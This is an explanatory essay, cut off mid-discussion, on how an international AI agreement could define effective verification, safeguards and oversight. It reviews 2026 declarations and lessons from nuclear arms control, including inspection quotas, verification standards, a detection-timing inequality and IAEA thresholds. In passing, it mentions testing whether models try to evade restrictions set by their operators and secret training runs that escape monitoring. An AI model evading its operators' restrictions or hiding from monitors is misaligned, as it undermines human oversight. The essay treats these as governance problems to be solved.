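# What "effective" would have to mean in an international AI agreement: evidence of risk, safeguards and oversight

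## What are governments and companies asking for when they make AI cooperation conditional?

An international AI agreement is a set of commitments by states, sometimes joined by companies, about how they will build, test and use artificial intelligence. Pressure for one grew quickly in 2026. In June, a United Nations scientific panel warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, either on its own or when used by malicious people, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. In September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). So far, diplomacy has produced declarations and summit statements but no treaty that limits the most capable systems.

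Many who favour cooperation attach a condition to it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff of rival AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. In early November President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). At the end of that month OpenAI's co-founders proposed that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of machine intelligence, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

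The July request and the OpenAI proposal have opposite defaults when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. On a plain reading, the July statement lets companies keep building until somebody shows a need to slow down, while OpenAI's proposal requires them to wait at the threshold until they have shown that their safeguards work. Yet supporters of either could sincerely say that they want sufficient evidence and adequate safeguards.

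### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it tends to try to get around restrictions its operators have set. *Oversight* is supervision of a developer by a body with access, expertise and the power to act, including the power to forbid some of what the developer does.

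*Monitoring* is collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing, and *verification* is using that information to judge whether the party is complying. For example, a government is monitoring when it photographs a rival's data centre from orbit, and verifying when its officials decide whether the building matches what the rival declared. Two honest governments can look at the same photograph and disagree about whether it matches.

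"Safeguards" has two established meanings. In AI it means measures that keep a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, watching how people use it, protecting its files from theft and keeping the ability to shut it down. In nuclear law it means the accounting and inspection through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear safeguards are therefore a form of verification, while AI safeguards are part of what somebody might want to verify. Diplomats could easily misunderstand each other. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the Security Council on 24 November, he named nuclear energy among the technologies that had earned public trust and asked states to agree on "the safeguards those risks demand", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up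 guardrails for AI* (2026). A nuclear inspector could take that as a request for inspections, while an AI engineer would probably think of refusals and off switches.

### The Call for Control, September

The first of the autumn's main texts, the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), appeared on 21 September with 22 signatories. They were Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing.

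The signatories want companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with qualified evaluators who have "sufficient access to assess risks". They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which agreed duties begin to apply.

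Almost every key term there is open to interpretation. "Sufficient access" could mean an account on the finished product or weeks inside the company with the model's files, the training records and the staff. An evaluator with only an account can learn a good deal about how that product behaves but nothing about a stronger model that the company has not announced. The signatories use "mandatory" without indicating whose law would impose the requirement. They also don't specify what would be verified, so "verification" might mean checking that a company ran its tests or that a government kept its word. For the capability thresholds, they name no ability, no level and nobody to measure them, and the only consequence they attach to crossing one is that states meet.

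The Call still has value because it puts twenty governments on record as wanting testing before release and as willing to consider an international body. But nothing in the text would settle a dispute between a company and its critics over what satisfies it.

### The Paris Declaration, November

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, France gathered governments and companies in Paris to sign a longer text. Its official versions list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil-society signers. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published online the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom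 but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, for a total of nine states and nine companies. According to the Canadian page, the text remains open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra states. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

The wording also differs between versions. In the Dutch text and the host's own version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits "verification". The discrepancy may be a drafting accident, and it makes little practical difference, since the word appears nowhere else in the Dutch text and no later commitment specifies what verification would involve.

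The commitments the signatories did make are more practical than the September text. They promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share information on serious incidents. Policy makers will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have fail-safe mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use.

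The shutdown clause is the firmest in the document, but it covers only operations "within their control". Once a company has released an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, it cannot switch off the copies.

The clause on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders very little access today could continue to do so and accurately say that it was following its existing practice. No one specifies who decides what is appropriate. In September the leaders had asked for mandatory testing. The text that the companies co-signed only commits developers to "support" testing, with these qualifiers, probably because the companies would not otherwise have signed.

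"Rigorous" has a different weakness. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", so a standard counts as rigorous when a national authority adopts it. One country's authority could require a month of adversarial testing and another's only a completed form, and companies that met either requirement would be in strict compliance. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. The complaint is fair about the testing and standards clauses, but less so about the shutdown clause, because an outsider could at least ask a company to demonstrate the switch.

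### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, whose agreement matters most for frontier models, have signed neither text but have talked to each other instead. At a White House summit in September, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders nonetheless agreed to set up a channel on AI safety and, by the White House's account, to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

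Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and Chinese officials said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the minor financial site BigGo Finance, calls the guardrails "minimum" and reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. The most specific account came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the day after the meeting that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the fuller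 quotation in Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026), Bessent spoke of barring autonomy for "major military actions".

Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. So it has no signatories and consists only of undefined words. "Major" could include or exclude a drone strike. A human is "involved" if an officer approves each target, and arguably also if an officer turned the system on that morning.

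China's stated principle is human control, and Beijing has been courting other countries with open-source AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). The US administration prefers voluntary measures. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told foreign leaders that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). In September the administration had hosted the leading companies for an accord under which they police themselves. At the end of November, Amodei asked for binding rules, including audits and evaluators inside the companies. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but startups cannot (VandeHei and Allen).

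"Human control" is thus the one phrase that both capitals use. Neither has said what observation would show that humans had lost it.

### Guterres's year, and the countries without developers

At the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish "independent, credible oversight", in the wording of Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's own news service reported a more modest request, that states "begin discussions" on such a framework, as reproduced in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). These are quite different demands, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to clarify which was meant. He suggested that countries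 start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). No state has signed up to the deadline. The meaning of "independent" also matters, since an oversight body can be independent of the companies and still answer to the governments that fund it.

The Bridgetown meeting also raised a concern that gets little attention in talks between the big powers. Most countries have no frontier developer. If access to advanced models comes to depend on having an accredited evaluator or an approved oversight body, a country that cannot pay for one fails the condition even if it has done nothing dangerous. Xinhua reported that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted all countries to have the chance to develop, test and use AI as they see fit, and that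 participants proposed shared regional pools of processors to give poorer countries basic computing power. According to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the summit, Mottley argued that a country that cannot understand and supervise AI systems cannot protect its own people, and she did not present her position as a case against safety rules. In the same report, Guterres wanted countries to be able to test whether AI systems run safely in local conditions. A test done in English in a California office may be of little use to a health ministry elsewhere.

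*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) sets out a more detailed version. Finlay and co-author Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the safety track of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. They accept strict conditions on release, under which no new system should come out until independent testers have measured it against agreed thresholds. In return, they want a common baseline that countries can adapt and a trust fund that pays for poorer governments to take part, modelled on the fund behind the UN's climate science panel. Their proposal would let those governments help write the tests, a stronger position than only receiving the results.

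### Four things that "effective" can be about

All these texts and speeches apply the same few approving adjectives (effective, credible, adequate, rigorous) to four quite different things.

1. **The model's danger.** Can this model do serious harm, or does it tend to? The September thresholds belong here. Evaluators answer with tests and with records of incidents.
2. **The adequacy of its safeguards.** Do the protective measures hold against the people, or the model, that would defeat them? The Paris shutdown clause is an example. A very capable model behind strong safeguards may be acceptable where a weaker one with none is not.
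3. **The supervision of its developer.** Does some outside body see what the company does between tests, and can it intervene? Guterres's "independent oversight" is mostly about this.
4. **Another state's compliance.** Is a rival government doing what it promised? Here the party under examination may have strong reasons to hide things and an army to keep inspectors out.

Success on one does not guarantee success on the next. Suppose two rival states agree to test every frontier model before release, and inspectors correctly confirm that each state has enforced the rule on every model its companies released. Both states have complied fully, but a company in one of them keeps its strongest model in-house and uses it to design the successor. The agreement doesn't require tests of unreleased models, so nobody outside the company knows how dangerous the model is or what safeguards it has. This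 is close to current practice. VandeHei and Allen cite Axios reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A state can also break an agreement without creating danger, for example by concealing a data centre that it promised to declare but that contains only harmless models.

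## What has "effective verification" meant in arms control?

Governments have argued about the last of these four judgements, whether a rival is keeping its word, since the start of the nuclear age. Most written definitions of "effective" are American, because US presidents had to persuade the Senate that the United States could check whether other parties were complying with each treaty it joined.

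### Three inspections or seven

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Monitors could detect explosions in the air or at sea fairly easily, from radioactive debris and sound waves. A test deep underground sends out only seismic waves, as an earthquake does, so inspectors would have to visit the site when instruments could not tell the two apart. By February 1963 the United States wanted seven such visits a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would allow two or three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. Parallel talks about unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil were also stuck, with one side at seven and the other at three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, points out that neither side's figure for inspections came from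 a technical expert.

Seismologists could have supplied some of the ingredients, such as the number of ambiguous events, meaning tremors that might be either an earthquake or a bomb. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces how much that count changed over time. When experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958, they had data from only one underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called RAINIER. They accepted only one way of recognising an explosion, which was the direction the ground first moved. A bomb pushes outward in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station, whereas an earthquake should make it drop at some of them. But background noise often hid that first movement.

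The experts guessed that their proposed network would fail to identify 20 to 100 events a year the size of a 5-kiloton test. A few months later, after more tests in Nevada, the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney raised the estimate to between 700 and 3,000, with 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union at magnitude 4.75 or above. By the early 1970s it was clear that Romney's figure for the Soviet Union and China should have been about zero.

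Estimating the size of a bomb from the size of its tremor caused similar trouble. In 1960 American experts took magnitude 4.75 to mean about 20 kilotons. Later measurements related the magnitude m to the yield Y in kilotons by m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for the Nevada test site and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. At magnitude 4.75, these formulas give about 10 kilotons for Nevada and about 2.5 for Kazakhstan.

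Suppose, though, that everyone had agreed there were twelve ambiguous events a year. If one of them were a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site when they reached it, three inspections would have a 25 per cent chance of exposing the test and seven a 58 per cent chance. If the violator needed four tests to develop a weapon, hidden among the same twelve events, the chances of exposing at least one would rise to 75 and 99 per cent. Seismology can establish the number of ambiguous events, but not whether a 25 per cent risk of exposure would deter a Soviet leader.

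In 1960 the United States proposed a rule of inspecting about 30 per cent of unidentified events, which it thought would be enough to deter cheating. At the time, that meant twenty visits a year. Applied to the 1962 estimate of 10 to 15 events, the rule gives between three and five visits, closer to the Soviet number than to the American one. This comparison somewhat favours the Soviet position, because by 1962 the United States also wanted to ban tests below magnitude 4.75, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones.

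Soviet negotiators insisted from 1959 that the number of inspections was a political matter, while the West wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically. In January 1963 a Soviet diplomat still complained that Washington tied its quota to unidentified seismic events, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. The Soviets were right that the number was a political matter, although this position also suited them because they saw inspections as an opportunity for espionage.

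In the summer of 1963 the three governments gave up on banning underground tests and signed a treaty that banned all other nuclear tests and had no verification provisions. Over the next thirty years the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor underground testing as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. They had learned to tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of seismic wave. When the waves through the Earth's interior are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as an explosion's.

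The difference of four visits a year was only one obstacle to a full ban. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and Kennedy may not have had the Senate votes for a comprehensive treaty on any terms.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

By the 1970s the superpowers could count missile silos by satellite, and they turned to limits they could check from outside each other's territory. SALT II, signed in 1979, capped long-range missiles and bombers. The Carter administration called it "adequately verifiable", and a British minister told Parliament he had no reason to doubt that judgement (Hansard, 1979).

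Paul Warnke, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had explained the phrase to senators in February 1978, during the talks. His report appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). The agency conceded that some cheating might go undetected, but argued that small-scale cheating would not alter the strategic balance and that the United States would discover anything larger "in time to make an appropriate response".

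The agency also considered detection from the cheater's point of view. An American analyst would describe a slightly less than even chance of catching a violation as "low confidence", but a Soviet planner would probably see the same odds as "high risk". A cheater who breaks several provisions at once is also more likely to be caught. In a hypothetical case where a useful scheme requires four violations, and monitors have an independent 40 per cent chance of catching each one, the probability that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent.

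Warnke's agency compared the treaty with having no treaty, and was willing to accept some uncertainty if the agreement as a whole improved American security. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had taken the same position before the committee in November 1977. Senator John Glenn replied that the treaty would be worthless without some means of checking compliance.

Officials in the Reagan administration thought the "adequate verification" standard was too lax. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) reports that they believed the Soviet Union might break provisions even when this created no military risk, and that the United States would suffer politically if it appeared to tolerate such violations. Under their new standard, "effective verification", monitoring was supposed to detect those lesser violations too.

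By 1988, however, the definition no longer included lesser violations. That year the administration's arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, defined "effective verification" for senators considering the INF Treaty, under which the two superpowers agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes his definition. If the Soviets exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would find out early enough to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Woolf quotes testimony in which Nitze promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

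Secretary of State James Baker repeated this definition in 1992 for START, the treaty that cut long-range nuclear arsenals. He also restored the coverage of lesser violations, saying that verification should reveal "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk to U.S. security".

| Element | SALT II: "adequate" (Warnke's agency, 1978) | INF: "effective" (Nitze, 1988) | START: "effective" (Baker, 1992) |
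|---|---|---|---|
| Violations to detect | Cheating large enough to alter the strategic balance | Any militarily significant breach | The same, plus patterns of marginal violations |
| Certainty | High confidence | High but not perfect confidence | No level given |
| Deadline | In time for an appropriate response | In time for an effective response | The same; none for marginal violations |
| Result of the response | Not specified; US weapons programmes compensate for uncertainty | The violator loses the benefit | The same; none specified for marginal violations |
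| Main means of checking | Satellites and other monitoring from outside | Those, plus data exchanges, inspections and monitors outside one missile factory in each country | Those, plus more kinds of inspection, warhead counts and data from missile tests |

Woolf finds that "adequate" and "effective" meant much the same in practice, particularly when officials were defending a treaty in the Senate. That seems right for what monitors must detect and by when, but the definitions differ more on the response. Warnke's agency asked for an appropriate response without saying what it had to achieve, whereas Nitze required that the violator gain nothing. Baker's addition is easy to satisfy on paper, since it sets no deadline and requires no particular response.

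No version gives a test for whether a violation is militarily significant, and people who agreed that a breach had occurred could still disagree about its significance. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing the SS-25 missile as a leading example. Hafemeister, a physicist who worked for the Senate committee during the START debate, said that a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly violated the treaty on missile defences but had no military significance.

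The INF Treaty soon produced a harder case. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. The United States learned only then that the Soviet Union had transferred 72 of these missiles to three allies before the treaty took effect. American officials concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty's elimination rules, though Hafemeister notes that the United States had a similar arrangement with West Germany over Pershing missiles.

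American monitoring had therefore missed 72 missiles for more than two years after the signing. The Soviets had destroyed 1,846 others, and the administration decided that the SS-23s were not worth delaying START over. That may well have been the right decision, but it also shows how loose Nitze's definition can be, because officials can always decide afterwards that a violation they failed to find was not significant.

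### The timing test

Nitze's definition describes a race, which can be written as an inequality. Start the clock when the violation begins. Let D be the time until the other government has found the evidence and concluded that it shows a violation, R the time it then needs to respond effectively, and A the time the violator needs to gain an advantage that no response could cancel. Verification is effective if

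**D + R < A**

Suppose a state secretly rebuilds a banned missile force that will take 24 months to become militarily decisive. Its rival's satellites and inspectors find the evidence after 9 months, officials argue for 4 months about what it means, and the countermeasure takes another 8 months. The total is 21 months, so verification is effective, with 3 months to spare. If the officials argue for 8 months, the total is 25 months and verification fails, even though the treaty and the monitoring are unchanged.

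Different parts of an arms control policy affect different terms. Inspections shorten D. Research programmes and spare industrial capacity shorten R, which is why Warnke's agency counted them in favour of SALT II. Restrictions on testing and training lengthen A, and Nitze relied heavily on them. In a speech of December 1987, reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF* (1988), he admitted that nobody could guarantee that the Soviets had not hidden a missile. Inspections at any time and in any place might come close to a guarantee, but the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on its territory. He argued that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States detecting it, so they could not turn a secret stock into a significant force. According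 to the Los Angeles Times (1988), former CIA director William Colby similarly told senators that Moscow could hide several weapons but not an effective military force.

Detection is partly luck, so D is a range of possible times. In the invented example, the argument and the countermeasure take 12 of the 24 months, leaving 12 to find the evidence. If monitors have a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any month, their chance of finding it within 12 months is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, they would need a chance of about 17.5 per cent each month. Defining "high confidence" means choosing the overall probability of detection, and none of the three definitions gives one.

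Critics of the INF Treaty were often more worried about R. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argues that Washington had failed since 1961 to react effectively to Soviet violations, so better detection would change little. Woolf reports that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to do nothing about a violation, because it lacked either the forces or the political will. If they were right, R would have no upper limit, and even instant detection would fail the test.

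For AI, A may be short. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain amount of compute, the processing power used to train a model. He argues that monitors who discover a secret run only after the developer has trained and copied the model have gained information but no warning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a secret run takes four months, monitors need three months to find it, and governments need two more to act. The response would come a month too late. A state can destroy a prohibited missile, but a trained model is a set of files, and nobody can be sure of having found every copy.

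### Verification as a reason to refuse

In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a large enough underground cavity could muffle a nuclear test. Because the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently, the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. A 20-kiloton test would then look like one of less than 0.1 kilotons. A US government panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely, which would make the same test look like one of 2 kilotons.

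According to Richards and Zavales, the physicist Hans Bethe, who presented the theory to the Soviets with Latter, recalled that they seemed stunned that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. The Soviets came to accept the theory but doubted that anyone could put it into practice. Tests with chemical explosives in 1960 generally supported Latter's theory, though muffling weakened signals by a factor of less than 300. In 1963 Romney was still telling Congress that muffling could weaken signals by a factor of 200.

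Muffling a test proved difficult even when it didn't have to be secret. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a 0.1-kiloton test, which they expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building the cavity. Daley thinks that muffling was a real technique, and that its opponents and supporters each picked the assumptions about geology and construction that helped them.

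The objection persisted after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. According to Richards and Zavales, the 50 main seismic stations in its planned network would detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. If the two formulas above hold for explosions this small, that magnitude corresponds to roughly 0.15 kilotons in Nevada and 0.025 kilotons in Kazakhstan, far below anything Washington had asked for in 1963.

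On 13 October 1999 the US Senate nevertheless voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority. Jesse Helms presided over the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's final hearing on it. Hafemeister recalls that in the START debate Helms had championed those who expected massive Soviet cheating.

Opponents mainly argued that monitors would miss very small or muffled tests, and that the United States might need to test its own weapons to keep them reliable. The first argument was literally true, because the treaty bans explosions of any size and no seismic network can detect them all. Under Nitze's definition, however, opponents also had to show that undetectable tests would give the violator a significant advantage. The second argument was not about verification, so better seismology could not have answered it. We therefore cannot tell from the vote how many senators would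 have changed their minds if the monitoring had been better.

The technical case against the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention was stronger. The 1972 convention bans biological weapons but has no inspection system, and negotiators had spent more than six years drafting one. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would do little to expose cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. Daley, drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, says part of the difficulty is that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Inspectors could therefore examine a fermenter used for weapons and find no evidence of it if they came on a day when it was making something else. Daley also blames ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls.

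Less than a year later, the same administration signed the Moscow Treaty, in which the United States and Russia promised to reduce their deployed nuclear warheads. The treaty had no verification provisions and, as Woolf points out, no agreed definition of the warheads it limited. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that detailed measures were unnecessary because neither side had an interest in cheating.

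These positions are less contradictory than they look. Rumsfeld also said that the United States no longer sized its forces against Russia's, so, in terms of the inequality, a Russian violation would bring no decisive advantage however long it lasted. But this was a judgement about Russia's intentions and importance in 2002, not about how well anyone could count warheads.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

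The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley summarises, argues that monitoring capability never determines by itself what counts as adequate verification. Scientists can establish how small an explosion their instruments can detect, how often they raise false alarms and what evasion would cost. Political leaders then decide how much of the remaining risk they will tolerate. In Gallagher's account, rivals therefore have to negotiate what counts as "adequate" much as they negotiate the limits themselves.

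The 1963 numbers fit this well, and so does a 1987 dispute over a treaty that capped the size of underground tests. Six American agencies had to decide whether the Soviets had exceeded the cap. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on the issue, recalls that they split three to three. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA saw no probable violation, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary's office saw one. They disagreed about how to correct for the different geology of Nevada and Kazakhstan, the same problem that had misled the negotiators of 1960. President Reagan broke the tie by declaring a "likely" violation. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after direct measurements at the Soviet site.

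Politics may also affect how much verification a treaty gets. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how deeply inspectors can look and whether inspections happen automatically. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8, against 53.7 for the INF Treaty and 58.7 for START, and the researchers attribute such outliers more to the politics of the negotiations than to the danger of the weapons. The scores are rough. They came from a two-day research sprint, depend on weights the team chose, and do not estimate whether monitors would catch a violation in time.

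Some governments have used verification as a pretext. *The politics of verification*, a chapter by the physicist Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives an example from the talks that preceded SALT II. President Nixon told his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads. Smith later wrote that Nixon must have known the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. Krass explains that this tactic is always available because evidence can prove that a state has cheated but can never prove that it has complied.

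Krass nonetheless thought that most arms control proposals raised genuine concerns about verification, and some objections did expose real defects. In 1960 the Soviets proposed that inspectors could visit the site of a seismic event only if several stations located it to within 200 square kilometres and it was no more than 60 kilometres deep. In December 1961 the United States set off a 3-kiloton bomb about 350 metres down in a New Mexico salt bed. Seismic estimates put the depth at about 130 kilometres and missed the location by enough to leave the site outside the permitted area. The Soviet rules would therefore have barred inspectors from visiting the site of a nuclear explosion.

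Accepting a defective verification system also has drawbacks. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) published the argument that governments which wrongly believe a treaty has reduced a threat are less likely to try something that works, and that a state which expects to escape detection has more reason to cheat. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses Gallagher's argument to justify signing any agreement on offer. It doesn't refute her, though, because someone still has to decide which defects are too large to accept.

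One way to tell a genuine objection from a pretext is to ask what would satisfy the person making it. By that test, the American objection in 1963 looks fairly genuine, because the negotiators lowered their demand from twenty inspections to seven as their seismologists learned more. Nixon's demand looks like a pretext, since by Smith's account he made it expecting a refusal.

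## How did the nuclear regime turn its conditions into numbers and rules?

Nitze could promise senators early detection of "militarily significant" cheating without using numbers to define "early" or "militarily significant". IAEA inspectors needed numbers because someone had to decide how many fuel rods to check on each visit. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to build nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear material. Under the IAEA's model agreement for these inspections, their objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, whether for a bomb or for an unknown purpose.

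The agreement left "timely" and "significant" undefined. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), a group of technical advisers spent several years on the problem and in 1977 proposed values that they called provisional guidelines. The most important of these values are still in use.

### How much, how soon and how surely

A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. *Conversion time* is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The *timeliness goal* is the longest the IAEA wants a diversion to go undetected. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the goals come from Cochran's list for states where the IAEA has not ruled out secret facilities.

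| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in fresh compounds such as oxides | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 per cent uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

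The last number is the detection probability, the chance that inspectors will notice if a significant quantity is missing. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course from the Los Alamos laboratory, gives it as 90 per cent for plutonium and highly enriched uranium and 50 per cent for low-enriched uranium.

In 1983 the IAEA wrote that such numbers "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that policy had to play a part. The figure of 8 kg for plutonium goes back to a 1967 United Nations report. Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argue that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. By their estimates, a highly skilled designer could make a one-kiloton bomb from 1 kg of plutonium. But a low-skilled designer who wants 20 kilotons would need 6 kg by the same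 estimates, which is not far from 8 kg after some allowance for waste. So the dispute is largely about which bomb-maker the rule should be based on. The IAEA knew that advanced techniques reduce the amount needed, but in 1983 it set them aside as special cases.

It also admitted that the political importance of a significant quantity varies. The loss of 8 kg of plutonium could cause a crisis in some countries but would hardly matter in a state that already has a nuclear arsenal.

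The conversion times have a firmer basis. Cochran checked the shortest one against the Hiroshima bomb and worked out that Los Alamos must have made the last of its uranium parts in nine days or less. He objects instead to the detection goals, because a state with plutonium metal could have its bomb parts ready in ten days, yet the IAEA allows itself a month for detection. The timing test, D + R < A, therefore fails because detection alone takes longer than A. Cochran adds that even a month is too short for diplomacy, or for the IAEA to report to its board and the board to the Security Council.

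The goals are loose partly because plants have to operate. To count everything in a plutonium plant, the operator must stop production and clean out the equipment, which often takes more than ten days, so a plant that had to do a full count every ten days would never run. Partial counts, cameras and seals fill some of the gap. The IAEA also thought a sudden large diversion unlikely, because the state would know that the next count would expose it and could instead leave the NPT legally at three months' notice. This is a reasonable argument about deterrence, but if a state did divert material, the next count might come too late to stop it from building a bomb.

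Limited funding loosened the goals further. In 1979 inspectors carried out only 39 per cent of the inspection work that the IAEA and its members had agreed on, and in 1981 only about 54 per cent.

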